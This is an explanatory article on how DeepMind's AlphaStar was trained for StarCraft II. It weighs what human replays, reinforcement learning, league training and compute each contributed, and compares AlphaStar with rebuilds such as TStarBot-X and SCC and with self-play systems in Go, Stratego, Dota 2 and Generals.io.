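# AlphaStar as evidence about imitation learning and reinforcement learning at scale

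## How AlphaStar was built and trained

AlphaStar is a program developed by the London company DeepMind to play the video game StarCraft II. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level, the highest league on the game's public servers. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by playing against a large population of other learning programs. People have cited AlphaStar as evidence for quite different conclusions: that scale works, that such systems depend on human data, and that large language models are trained the same way. How well it supports any of these depends on how its training worked. The main account is *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature*.

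### The game and the policy

In a standard match of Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II, two players fight over a map. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with its own units and buildings, starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army, and loses once all their buildings are gone. Both players act at the same time, and each takes thousands of actions in a game. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind study of the same game, reports that the average game lasts about 11 minutes, or 15,000 steps of the game's internal clock. A single action combines an order (move, build, attack), the units that carry it out, a target, and the time to wait before acting again. This gives about 10^26 possible actions per step, compared with 18 in the Atari games researchers had used as an earlier test. Players see enemy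 units only where their own units have sight, so they have to scout. Strategies also beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single plan is best against everyone.

AlphaStar chooses its actions using a policy, a function that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. The function is a neural network that takes in everything the player has observed and done since the start of the game. It builds an action piece by piece, with each piece affecting the probabilities of the next. Vinyals and colleagues liken this to language modelling. The network has 139 million weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes, but only 55 million are needed for playing. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a smaller, similar system, attributes the other 84 million to the part that estimates, during training, who is going to win.

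The two basic ways to set such weights are imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL). Imitation learning, termed supervised learning in the Nature paper, trains a policy to predict what humans did in recorded games. RL trains a policy by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely. Self-play is RL in which the agent's opponents are copies of itself. AlphaStar used all of these in a fixed order.

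### Learning from replays

DeepMind trained AlphaStar's networks, one for each race, on 971,000 replays, which are anonymised recordings of games published by Blizzard. The players all had a match-making rating (MMR) above 3,500, which put them in the top 22%. MMR is Blizzard's measure of skill, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. At each recorded decision, the network produced probabilities for every part of the action, and training adjusted the weights to bring those probabilities closer to what the human had done.

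The researchers also extracted a strategy statistic, z, from every replay. It contains the player's build order (the first 20 buildings and units) and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z as an additional input, so it learned how a player with that plan tends to continue. The researchers blanked out z in 10% of cases, which taught the same network to play without being given a plan.

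DeepMind then fine-tuned the policy on 16,000 winning replays by players above 6,200 MMR. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, this raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" computer opponent from 87% to 96%. The resulting agent, before any reinforcement learning, is called AlphaStar Supervised.

### Reinforcement learning

In the second stage the agents played each other. They received a reward only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind did not discount the reward over time, so a win after half an hour counted as much as a win after five minutes.

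A single reward after thousands of actions gives very little to learn from. AlphaStar's training therefore also included a value function, which predicts the final result from the current situation. An action becomes more likely when the game afterwards goes better than predicted, and less likely when it goes worse. During training, the value function received the opponent's observations as well as the player's own, which made its estimates less noisy. The policy never received the opponent's observations, and the value function is not used in real matches.

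A practical difficulty is that thousands of games run in parallel while a central learner keeps changing the policy. The learner is always studying games that a slightly older policy played, and with so many possible actions, old and new policies rarely agree for many steps in a row. Three techniques dealt with this:

- V-trace updates the policy. It weights each recorded action by how likely the current policy is to take it, relative to the older policy that actually took it, with the weight capped at 1. If the older policy gave an action a probability of 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.1, the action counts for a fifth.
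- TD(λ), short for temporal difference learning, updates the value function. It moves each prediction towards a blend of later predictions and the final result. DeepMind left out the correction for old data here, accepting some bias in exchange for steadier estimates.
- The upgoing policy update (UPGO), which was new, gives an action credit for what really followed for as long as the later moves were at least as good as the value function expected. From the first worse-than-expected move onwards it substitutes the value function's estimate, so that a good opening does not take the blame for a blunder ten minutes later.

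### Three uses of human games

None of these techniques solves the problem of finding a good strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so RL will push it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would have to hit by chance on a precise sequence of orders, over thousands of steps, that both builds them and uses them well, and it would be rewarded only when the game ends. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post of 30 October that accompanied the paper, the team wrote that there was "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge, even with a strong system of self-play. That judgement concerned searches that start from random play with methods like theirs, and it does not prove that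 every other method would fail.

Their answer was to bring in human games at three separate points.

The first is the starting weights, which every agent copies from the imitation-trained policy, so it can already carry out many complete human strategies when RL begins.

A KL penalty also applies throughout RL. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the penalty grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of the imitation-trained policy. The agent can still depart from human habits, but only if doing so wins enough games to outweigh the penalty.

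Human games also supplied rewards. In part of their training, the main agents (the ones DeepMind meant to keep) received a z drawn at random from the human data, plus extra reward for following it. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another, measured how closely they followed the build order. Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ, measured how closely they matched the units and buildings made. Each type of extra reward was switched on with a probability of 25%. The rest of the time, the agents were free to choose their own strategy, and AlphaStar later played people online without any z.

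Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), who rebuilt the system at small scale in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, also count three uses of human data and think that is too many. They argue that an agent so tied to human data is more likely to copy people than to explore new strategies. DeepMind would presumably reply that without this data the agent would hardly have explored anything useful. Either way, "imitation first, then RL" is too simple a description, since two of the three uses continue throughout RL. Choosing what to put into z also took human knowledge, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

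### The league

The remaining choice was which opponents the agent should train against. In plain self-play, an agent can cycle through strategies indefinitely, as if switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, while seeming to improve with each switch. Fictitious self-play, an older method, prevents this in theory by having the agent play all its past versions equally often, but it wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats almost every time.

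DeepMind's version, prioritised fictitious self-play, draws opponents unequally. Let x be the probability that the learning agent beats a given saved opponent. The chance of drawing opponent B is then

f(x for B) ÷ (the sum of f(x) over all the candidates)

where f is a weighting function. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, in which a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. Liu and colleagues use p = 2 for main agents in their version. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. With three saved opponents the two rules work out as follows.

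| Agent's win rate against the opponent (x) | (1 − x)² | Chance of drawing it | x(1 − x) | Chance of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

Equal proportions would give each opponent a third of the games. Under the squared rule, the agent plays most of its games against the opponent it usually loses to, so a good average win rate cannot hide a rare strategy that beats the agent.

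League training combines this rule with agents in different roles. During training, all of the agents add frozen copies of themselves to a growing pool. Main agents are trained to beat all opponents. They play 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against opponents chosen from the whole pool by the rule above. The other 15% are against frozen copies of main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters. Each main agent adds a copy of itself to the pool every 2 billion steps.

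Main exploiters look only for weaknesses in the current main agents. If an exploiter wins less than 20% of the time, it spends half its games on older, easier versions of them. It enters the pool once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, and then goes back to the imitation-trained weights and starts again. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the pool can counter. They enter the pool on a similar condition, with a limit of 2 billion steps, and each time have a 25% chance of the same reset, whereas main agents never reset.

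After a reset, an exploiter starts its search again from human play. Human replays therefore remain a source of new attacks throughout training, and the main agents have to learn to counter them.

The pool contained the cycles that DeepMind had worried about. Across all the saved players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors triples that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters made up most of the pool, but that explains only some of the 15,000-fold difference. The main agents mostly improved rather than cycling through strategies.

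### The size of the run

The league trained 12 agents at a time. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. AlphaStar Mid refers to the main agents after 27 days, and AlphaStar Final refers to the main agents at the end. Han and colleagues calculate from the published figures that the run played 192,000 matches at once on 50,400 CPU cores.

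Each agent also used 32 third-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks). "TPU" is ambiguous here, and the ambiguity changes the total by a factor of four. The paper's description of the equipment gives each agent a learner with 128 cores and another 16 devices of eight cores each for choosing moves, which makes 256 cores. Spread over 32 TPUs, that is eight cores apiece. A chip of this generation has two cores, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, so each "TPU" was four chips:

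12 agents × 32 TPUs × 4 chips × 44 days = 67,584 chip-days

That is equivalent to one chip running for about 185 years. If each TPU is counted as a single chip, the total is 16,896 chip-days instead. Google Cloud lists a peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second per chip, so the whole run used at most about 7 × 10^23 floating-point operations. The true figure must be lower because chips do not run at peak speed for weeks on end. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimated that repeating the run would cost $3,244,032, at $8 an hour for an eight-core TPU, excluding tuning and evaluation.

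### Two AlphaStars

The system described above is the one in the Nature paper, but an earlier version had the same name. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post of 24 January, announced that this preliminary version had beaten two professional players in private matches in December 2018. It was also trained first by imitation and then in a league, but under easier conditions and with less training.

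| | Demonstration system, January 2019 | System in the Nature paper |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss only, against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps in matches with people | One | Four |
| View of the game | All visible units on the map at once | Through a camera that the agent has to move |
| Limit on actions | Looser | At most 22 in any 5 seconds |
| Start of the league | Included agents from earlier experiments | Imitation-trained agents only |
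| Training | 14 days, 16 TPUs per agent | 44 days, 32 TPUs per agent |
| What played | Several agents, drawn from the league's least exploitable mixture | One network per race |

The camera is probably the most important difference when comparing the systems with people. A human player can watch only one part of the map closely at a time and has to decide where to look. The January system did not have to make that decision in the matches it won, but the later one had to use some of its limited actions to move the camera.

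## Experiments on what human games and compute contributed

DeepMind tested AlphaStar's components with ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much it contributed. Rerunning the whole league for each component would have taken too much compute, so Vinyals and colleagues used a much smaller setup with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and at most 10 billion training steps. Most of these runs had no exploiters, and the agent played half its games against itself and half against its past versions, chosen by the prioritised rule.

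### Removing the human games

The table below runs from an agent trained without human games to one that used them in all three ways: to set its starting weights, in the KL penalty and through z. The ratings are on the Elo scale, which works like MMR, and a bot that never acts is rated zero.

| Agent | Elo | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No human games | 149 | |
| Imitation only | 936 | +787 |
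| RL from the imitation-trained weights | 1,020 | +84 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | +380 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 | +140 |

On this scale, the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot is rated 418 and its "Elite" bot 603. The agent trained from scratch was therefore weaker than the "Very Easy" bot, which is meant for new players.

The paper's formula turns a rating gap into a probability of winning:

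P(player 1 wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two ratings. The 84 points that RL added to imitation give a 55% chance of winning, which is barely better than a coin toss. The next 520 points, from the KL penalty and z together, give 79%. The paper also offers an approximation based on the normal distribution, which puts the same gaps at 58% and 90%. Both versions are rough. They predict that the imitation agent beats the Elite bot in 70% or 80% of games, but imitation agents actually won 87% before fine-tuning and 96% after it.

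At this budget, RL that only started from human play gained almost nothing over imitation, and most of the further improvement came from keeping the agent close to human play during training. This fits DeepMind's aircraft example, in which an agent without such guidance drops a strategy before learning to use it well. But the researchers added the components in a fixed order, so the 140 points for z measure its contribution with the penalty already in place. Without the penalty, z might add more or less.

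The choice of test opponents may also have favoured the human-trained agents. The 57 opponents were 17 agents trained to follow hand-picked strategies, plus the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters from the full Protoss run. All of them descend from the imitation-trained policy, so an agent that practises human strategies is well prepared for them. This may inflate the gains from the penalty and from z. This bias can't explain much of the from-scratch agent's failure, since the Very Easy bot never learned from replays either and did better against the same opponents.

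The short training time matters more. AlphaStar's learner processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, so over 44 days:

50,000 × 86,400 seconds × 44 days ≈ 190 billion steps per agent

The ablation limit of 10 billion steps is about 5% of that, or a little over two days of training. The share is nearer 10% if the limit counts only new steps, because the learner used each step twice. A single agent's ablation run was at most about 1% of the total for all 12 agents in the league.

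DeepMind reported no full-scale run without human games. The rating of 149 shows that learning StarCraft II from scratch is extremely slow with these methods, but it doesn't show how strong such an agent would become after 44 days, or after ten times as long. Older evidence supports the same conclusion and has the same limitation. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) tried standard deep RL agents, which reached roughly novice level on small exercises but made no significant progress on the full game.

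### Opponents, learning rules and network design

Exploiters raised the rating too. In the same short runs, main agents alone reached 1,540, adding main exploiters brought them to 1,693, and adding league exploiters brought them to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points is a little over half of what the KL penalty and z added. Better matchmaking may not explain the whole gain, because every exploiter is another learning agent that plays its own games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the three agent types significantly increase the computation needed for training. Some of the gain probably also comes from human games, because the exploiters reset to the imitation-trained weights.

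Plain self-play did surprisingly well on Elo, reaching 1,519 compared with 1,540 for the mixture of self-play and past opponents, but its agents forgot more about how to beat their earlier versions. DeepMind measured this by each agent's win rate against whichever of its own past versions it did worst against. Averaged over training, this was 46% for plain self-play and around 70% for the methods that included past opponents. Agents that played only past opponents avoided the forgetting but learned more slowly, reaching an Elo of 1,273 with the prioritised rule and 1,143 when they played past opponents in equal proportions.

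DeepMind compared learning rules by training agents against ten fixed league exploiters instead of a changing league. Agents trained with V-trace alone won 49% of games. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO as well raised it to 82%. Hiding the opponent's observations from the value function, which is unrelated to human games and is not used in real matches, cut the win rate from 82% to 22%.

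The results of imitation learning depended on the network's design as well as the data. A simple baseline network trained on human replays beat the Elite bot in only 7% of games, while the final design won 87%. Replacing the camera with a view of the whole map raised that to 96%. Allowing more actions per minute than the chosen limit made the RL agent worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have refined its small-scale fighting instead of learning varied strategies.

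### Rebuilding AlphaStar with less compute

Two teams in China rebuilt AlphaStar with much less compute. Han and colleagues at Tencent built TStarBot-X, which plays only Zerg against Zerg on one map. They used 144 graphics processors, and the whole system generated new game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

The researchers first copied AlphaStar's league as closely as they could, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents improved, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a rush of Zerglings or a push with Roaches (both cheap ground units). The researchers suspect that the agents explored too little. Training speed was also part of the problem, because an exploiter needed more than ten days to train for as many steps as one of AlphaStar's. When given less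 time, it restarted from the imitation-trained weights and never caught up with the main agent.

Their remedy was to put in more human knowledge:

- They fine-tuned six extra imitation agents, each on replays featuring a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for exploiters.
- Many exploiters continued from an earlier exploiter that was still competitive, so they no longer had to start over each time.
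- Hand-written rules nudged the main agent towards certain responses, such as building defences against air units after seeing one.
- For the last 15 days, a second KL penalty kept the main agent close to its own version of about 12 hours earlier during the first four minutes of each game.

The last change was a new penalty, added because of a problem with AlphaStar's original one, which held the main agent close to the imitation agent. TStarBot-X's imitation agent was weak and sometimes lost to players in Platinum, a middling league. Han and colleagues concluded that staying close to such a poor model stopped the main agent from improving efficiently. The agents improved much faster after the team added the new penalty. The finished system won all 24 games against two human Master players who did not specialise in Zerg, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

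TStarBot-X had less compute than AlphaStar, but it also had a network about a seventh of the size and a weaker imitation agent, and it was trained on only one race. Any of these differences could have contributed to the failure of its faithful copy of AlphaStar's recipe, so the failure doesn't show that the recipe only works with AlphaStar's compute.

The other rebuild makes compute look less decisive. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, describe StarCraft Commander, a system from the Beijing company inspir.ai that plays Terran. Its learner handled about 800 steps per second for each agent, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000. Over the 58 days that the longest-running main agent trained, this comes to about 4 billion steps, which is less than the limit in DeepMind's ablations. (Its league also contained other agents, as AlphaStar's did.)

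SCC kept both the KL penalty and z. Its main innovation was "agent branching", in which a new exploiter starts from the current main agent and receives extra reward for following a particular human strategy. Wang and colleagues give the example of the reaper rush, an early attack with fast Terran infantry that is common among human players. The rush was very hard for exploiters rewarded only for winning to discover and carry out well. Exploiters given z learned it, and the main agent then learned to defend against it. This is an example, within a single opening, of the exploration problem that DeepMind described.

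| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races in RL | All three | Zerg only | Terran only |
| Maps in RL | Four | One | One |
| Human replays | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
| Network weights | 139 million | 20 million | 49 million |
| Games at once for a main agent | 16,000 | 2,240 | About 1,000 |
| Days of training | 44 | 57 | 58 |
| Imitation agent's wins against the Elite bot | 96% | 90% | 97% |
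| Has to move a camera | Yes | No | No |

SCC won 17 of 20 games against four players ranked from Diamond to Grandmaster. In June 2020 it beat two champion professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2-0 each, though four games is a small sample. SCC played these matches on the map and in the match-up it had trained for, so they compare best with AlphaStar's demonstration of January 2019.

RL taught SCC more than how to play one match-up. Before RL, the agent beat the strongest cheating bot, which sees the whole map and gathers resources faster, in 8% to 38% of games, depending on the map and the opponent's race. After RL, it won at least 96% of games on every map and against every race tested, including maps and races absent from its RL training.

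The rebuilds suggest that training a strong player of one race takes far less compute than AlphaStar used, provided that human games guide the search. It is hard to tell how much AlphaStar's extra compute contributed to its breadth (three races, four maps, a camera), because neither team attempted those things. Later work with little compute relies on people in another way. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues extracted "macro-actions" from expert games, which cut the number of possible actions by an order of magnitude before RL began.

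### How far recorded games go on their own

If human games contribute so much, RL against live opponents may not be needed at all. Mathieu and colleagues studied this possibility with offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games and plays no new ones during training. They had 1.4 million human games and could use the results as well as the moves.

The most successful methods began with imitation and then made a limited improvement to the policy. One of them, offline actor-critic, uses a value function much as AlphaStar did, but trains it on recorded games between humans. The value function has to stay fixed. When it followed the changing policy instead, the agent improved at first and then got worse, as its play became unlike anything in the recordings. Another method left the policy unchanged and searched a few moves ahead during play. Several standard offline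 methods brought no gain over imitation, and deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, won no games against the built-in "very hard" bot.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| "Very hard" bot | 1,000 |
| Imitation | 1,380 |
| Imitation, fine-tuned on strong players' wins | 1,485 |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 |
| Imitation with search during play (best offline agent) | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar Supervised, fine-tuned | 1,545 |
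| AlphaStar Final | 2,968 |

These ratings use the standard chess formula, with powers of ten, and a different zero point, so they can't be compared with those in DeepMind's ablations. The best offline agent gained 198 points over plain imitation, which means it would win about three in four games against the imitation agent. Against AlphaStar Final, the same formula gives it about one win in 3,000. The gap is enormous, but that figure is imprecise because a rating becomes unreliable when a player wins practically every test game, as AlphaStar Final did.

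The original AlphaStar Supervised agent did almost as well as the best offline agent, but it had the advantage of using a separate network for each race, while the offline agents used a single network for all three.

More recordings of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. Imitation on a tenth of the games worked nearly as well as on the full set. Wang and colleagues similarly found that SCC's imitation agent reached about the same peak win rate with 4,638 replays as with 105,034, unless they also increased the number of examples in each training update. When Mathieu and colleagues kept only games by players above 6,000 MMR, the win rate against the very hard bot fell from 84% to 65%, because too few games remained. These stronger players' games were useful only for fine-tuning afterwards.

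Mathieu and colleagues describe the imitation policy as a smoothed version of all the players in the data. Offline RL can shift this policy towards the better choices but can't test new ones in live games. AlphaStar Final learned from live games, and it also used several orders of magnitude more compute. Comparing it with the offline agents therefore can't separate the benefit of live play from that of extra compute.

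### When human games hold an agent back

An experiment on Go seems to contradict DeepMind's ablation. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (later retitled *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*), Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a small 9×9 board. One agent learned from scratch by RL alone. The others first imitated expert games from the top 100 players, and some then continued with RL under a KL penalty that kept them close to the imitation-trained policy.

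| Opponent | Win rate of the agent trained from scratch |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then RL with a weak KL penalty (0.1) | 66% |
| Imitation, then RL with a stronger KL penalty (0.5) | 92% |

The agent performed worse the more tightly it was constrained to stay close to human play. But in StarCraft II, the same kind of constraint added 380 Elo points.

The two experiments conflict partly because they make different comparisons. DeepMind compared agents with and without the penalty, all of which had started from human play. In the Go experiment, both RL agents that began with human games also had the penalty, so the results are better evidence about the harm from the penalty than about the harm from starting with human games. Han, Pari and colleagues expect that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same best policy.

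The rest depends on how hard it is to find good play without human games. A 9×9 board has at most 81 places to put a stone, and even two players who move at random will finish a game with a winner, so RL has something to learn from at once and can soon find better moves than the experts'. After that, a penalty for leaving the experts' style mostly holds the agent back. In StarCraft II there are vastly more possible actions, and two random players would hardly ever destroy each other's bases. Human games supply whole strategies that the agent would otherwise almost never try. Staying close to them does little harm at that stage, because the agent has not found anything better.

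If this explanation is right, the same penalty could help or harm even within StarCraft II, depending on how good the human model is and how far training has progressed. TStarBot-X is some evidence for that, since its designers found the pull towards a weak imitation agent harmful. An agent trained under such a penalty can still depart from usual human play. SCC did so when it beat TIME in one game by landing large numbers of Vikings, which are aircraft that can also fight on the ground. Human players seldom use this strategy. AlphaStar's penalty may have started to hold it back during its 44 days of training, but DeepMind published results with and without the penalty only for the short runs.

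## Results in play, with and without human games

DeepMind's ablations covered at most a few days of training. In 2019, DeepMind tested the result of the full 44 days by having AlphaStar play against people on Battle.net, Blizzard's public matchmaking service.

### AlphaStar on the public ladder

AlphaStar Supervised started without a rating and played 30 games with each race. AlphaStar Mid also started without one and played 60 games with each. AlphaStar Final started from Mid's rating and played 30 with each, for a total of 360 games across the three versions. Blizzard's system chose the maps and the opponents. Only players who had opted in could meet AlphaStar, according to Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts. AlphaStar used an anonymous account and received no information about its opponent's identity.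 Most opponents had no way of knowing they were playing a program.

AlphaStar Supervised averaged 3,699 MMR, above 84% of ranked players. AlphaStar Mid was in the top 0.5%. AlphaStar Final reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which put it above 99.8% of ranked players and in the Grandmaster league with all three races. That league holds about 200 players in each region, so a Grandmaster is not necessarily as good as the world's best professionals.

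The average rating rose by about 2,350 points from Supervised to Final. If ladder ratings follow the paper's formula, a player with that lead wins more than 99 games in 100. Imitation alone had produced a better player than five out of six people on the ladder, and later training raised it to the top. Human games continued to guide that training, so the gain came from RL, the league and this guidance together.

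By the same formula, a rating based on only 30 games between equal players has a standard error of about 150 points, so the order of the three races may be partly due to luck. The gap between Supervised and Final is far too large to be due to luck.

A more serious limitation of the format was that players who didn't realise they were facing the same program again couldn't look for a mistake it repeated. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar over repeated play, but the league provides some indirect evidence. Main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents improved against a separate set of agents trained to follow particular human strategies. The exploiters are the better test, but they searched for weaknesses with the same learning methods as the main agents, and a person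 might notice something those methods miss.

### Matches against professionals

On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar won a demonstration match 5–0 against the professional player TLO, who played Protoss instead of his usual race. A week later, after more training, it also won 5–0 against MaNa, a higher-ranked professional who specialised in Protoss. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when MaNa played one more game against AlphaStar live and won.

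Korzekwa counts 11 agents across these 11 games, each rewarded in training for using its own set of units. The professionals therefore met a different opponent every time, often with a different plan, which made it hard to apply what they had learned in one game to the next. As a result, the 10–0 record provides as little evidence about repeated play as the ladder does.

In the live game, MaNa repeatedly flew a small force to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its army back to deal with the threat and set out again once it had gone. A good human player would have left a few defenders at home. While AlphaStar's army went back and forth, MaNa built an army strong enough to win.

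The agent in the live game had to move a camera, unlike the ten agents before it, and had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Korzekwa suspects that these two handicaps explain most of the loss, noting that the agent seemed less able to act on opposite sides of the map at once and less willing to split its forces. The other possibility is that all the agents had exploitable flaws and MaNa needed six games to find one. One game is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The later system learned to use a camera well enough to reach Grandmaster, which suggests that the camera was not a lasting obstacle, but anonymous ladder games were a poor test of whether tricks like MaNa's still worked.

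### Speed and precision

Many viewers thought that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through fast control of its units rather than strategy. A StarCraft II player who moves each unit individually during a battle can defeat a larger army. Simple bots have long been able to do this with dozens of units at once, while still losing to good players overall.

DeepMind answered that AlphaStar was no faster than a human, and the usual measure, actions per minute (APM), seemed to support this. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. Over the busiest five seconds, MaNa was again ahead, by 615 to 495.

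Korzekwa looked at what the two players were doing when their actions per minute (APM) peaked. MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was rapidly switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of its actions were precisely timed orders to units. Human peaks often include actions that are easy to produce. When Serral, then one of the best players in the world, reached 600 APM over ten seconds, about a third of the actions came from holding down a key to repeat the same command.

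Korzekwa therefore compared peaks during combat, using the five games that MaNa lost and 15 games between professionals.

| Five-second peaks | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals, outside combat | Often 550 to 600 |
| Professionals, in combat | Usually 200 to 350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| AlphaStar's lowest combat peak in a win over MaNa | Just under 500 |

He could not confidently identify any professional who exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat once he excluded repeated clicks and orders to buildings. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and it never misclicked. He concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thinks the question is harder than many of DeepMind's critics assumed. He chose the peaks by hand from a small number of games and often had difficulty separating combat orders from others. The finding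 concerns the demonstration agents, though people repeat it about AlphaStar in general.

The system in the Nature paper could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. This is about half of AlphaStar's earlier combat peaks and within the usual range for professionals, though the comparison is rough because the game's own counter can register an agent's actions differently. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's peak rates were substantially lower than those of human players, and that it also played with delays from the network and its own calculations. Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, approved these conditions, but he had joined the team and is an author of the paper.

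AlphaStar kept some advantages despite the limits. It still received a list of units with their exact positions and health, and it gave orders directly instead of aiming a mouse. Speed also still mattered, since tightening the limit in the ablations made the agent significantly weaker. Even so, superhuman speed is a plausible explanation for the 10–0 record but not for the Grandmaster ratings.

### Learning without human games elsewhere

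No AlphaStar agent trained from scratch had a ladder rating, and the one tested in the ablations lost to a bot meant for beginners. The evidence that RL can work without human games comes from other games, beginning with Go.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned in the same order as AlphaStar, first from expert games and then by RL. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, 4–1 in March 2016, as Plaat recounts in *Learning to Play* (2026). The following year, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started from random moves, and after three days of self-play it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. Its successor AlphaZero used the same approach to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

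The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler way of learning. DeepMind made a closer comparison by training the same kind of network on human games alone. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

AlphaZero learned from a search that AlphaStar did not have. Before each move, it uses the rules to look ahead through possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than its network would have picked immediately. Training then adjusts the network towards that move. AlphaZero can therefore learn from every position, long before it plays well enough for wins and losses to be informative. Such a search is much harder in StarCraft II because some units are hidden and the number of possible actions is enormous.

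Learning from scratch can still work in games with hidden information. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges an army of pieces, which the opponent identifies mainly by attacking them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* gives an estimate of 10^535 possible game states. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by self-play in 2022 and ranked third among human experts on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

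In 2026, Ataraxos, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford, beat the four-time Stratego world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws, after 163 million games of self-play. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) attributes its advantage to a second network that estimates what the hidden pieces are, which lets the system search plausible positions. The computing cost less than $8,000, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l'IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026). That is about a four-hundredth of the estimated cost of repeating AlphaStar's run, although part of the difference comes from cheaper hardware. Ataraxos also outperformed more expensive systems at Stratego, according to Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

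Dota 2 has more in common with StarCraft II than Stratego does. It is a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight in real time, whereas a Stratego player moves one piece at a time and can think before each move. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human games, playing 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

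People helped OpenAI Five in other ways. OpenAI used a shaped reward, which gives points for intermediate achievements such as earning gold, killing enemies and destroying towers, so the agent got feedback before the game ended. The matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. Hand-written scripts bought the heroes' items and set the order in which they gained abilities.

OpenAI faced a problem similar to DeepMind's aircraft example. Killing Roshan, a powerful monster, brings a large benefit, but a team that tries it too early dies, so the agents learned to stay away. The researchers randomized Roshan's health in training games so that the monster was sometimes easy to kill and the agents could discover that it was worth killing. OpenAI used its engineers' knowledge of the game to get past this kind of obstacle, whereas DeepMind used human games.

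A smaller system learned to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move armies across a grid, mostly without seeing each other, and try to capture the opposing general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent by plain self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing. In a shorter account under the same title, Straka and Schmid explain that they dropped imitation, shaped rewards and populations of agents, all of which earlier approaches had used. Trained for seven days on four graphics processors, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial on the public ladder.

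It also beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18. The first player had 256 games against the same agent in which to find a repeatable weakness, but still lost about three-quarters of them. AlphaStar never played that many games against one opponent in a published test.

| System | Game | Human games used | Other help from people | Training | Level reached |
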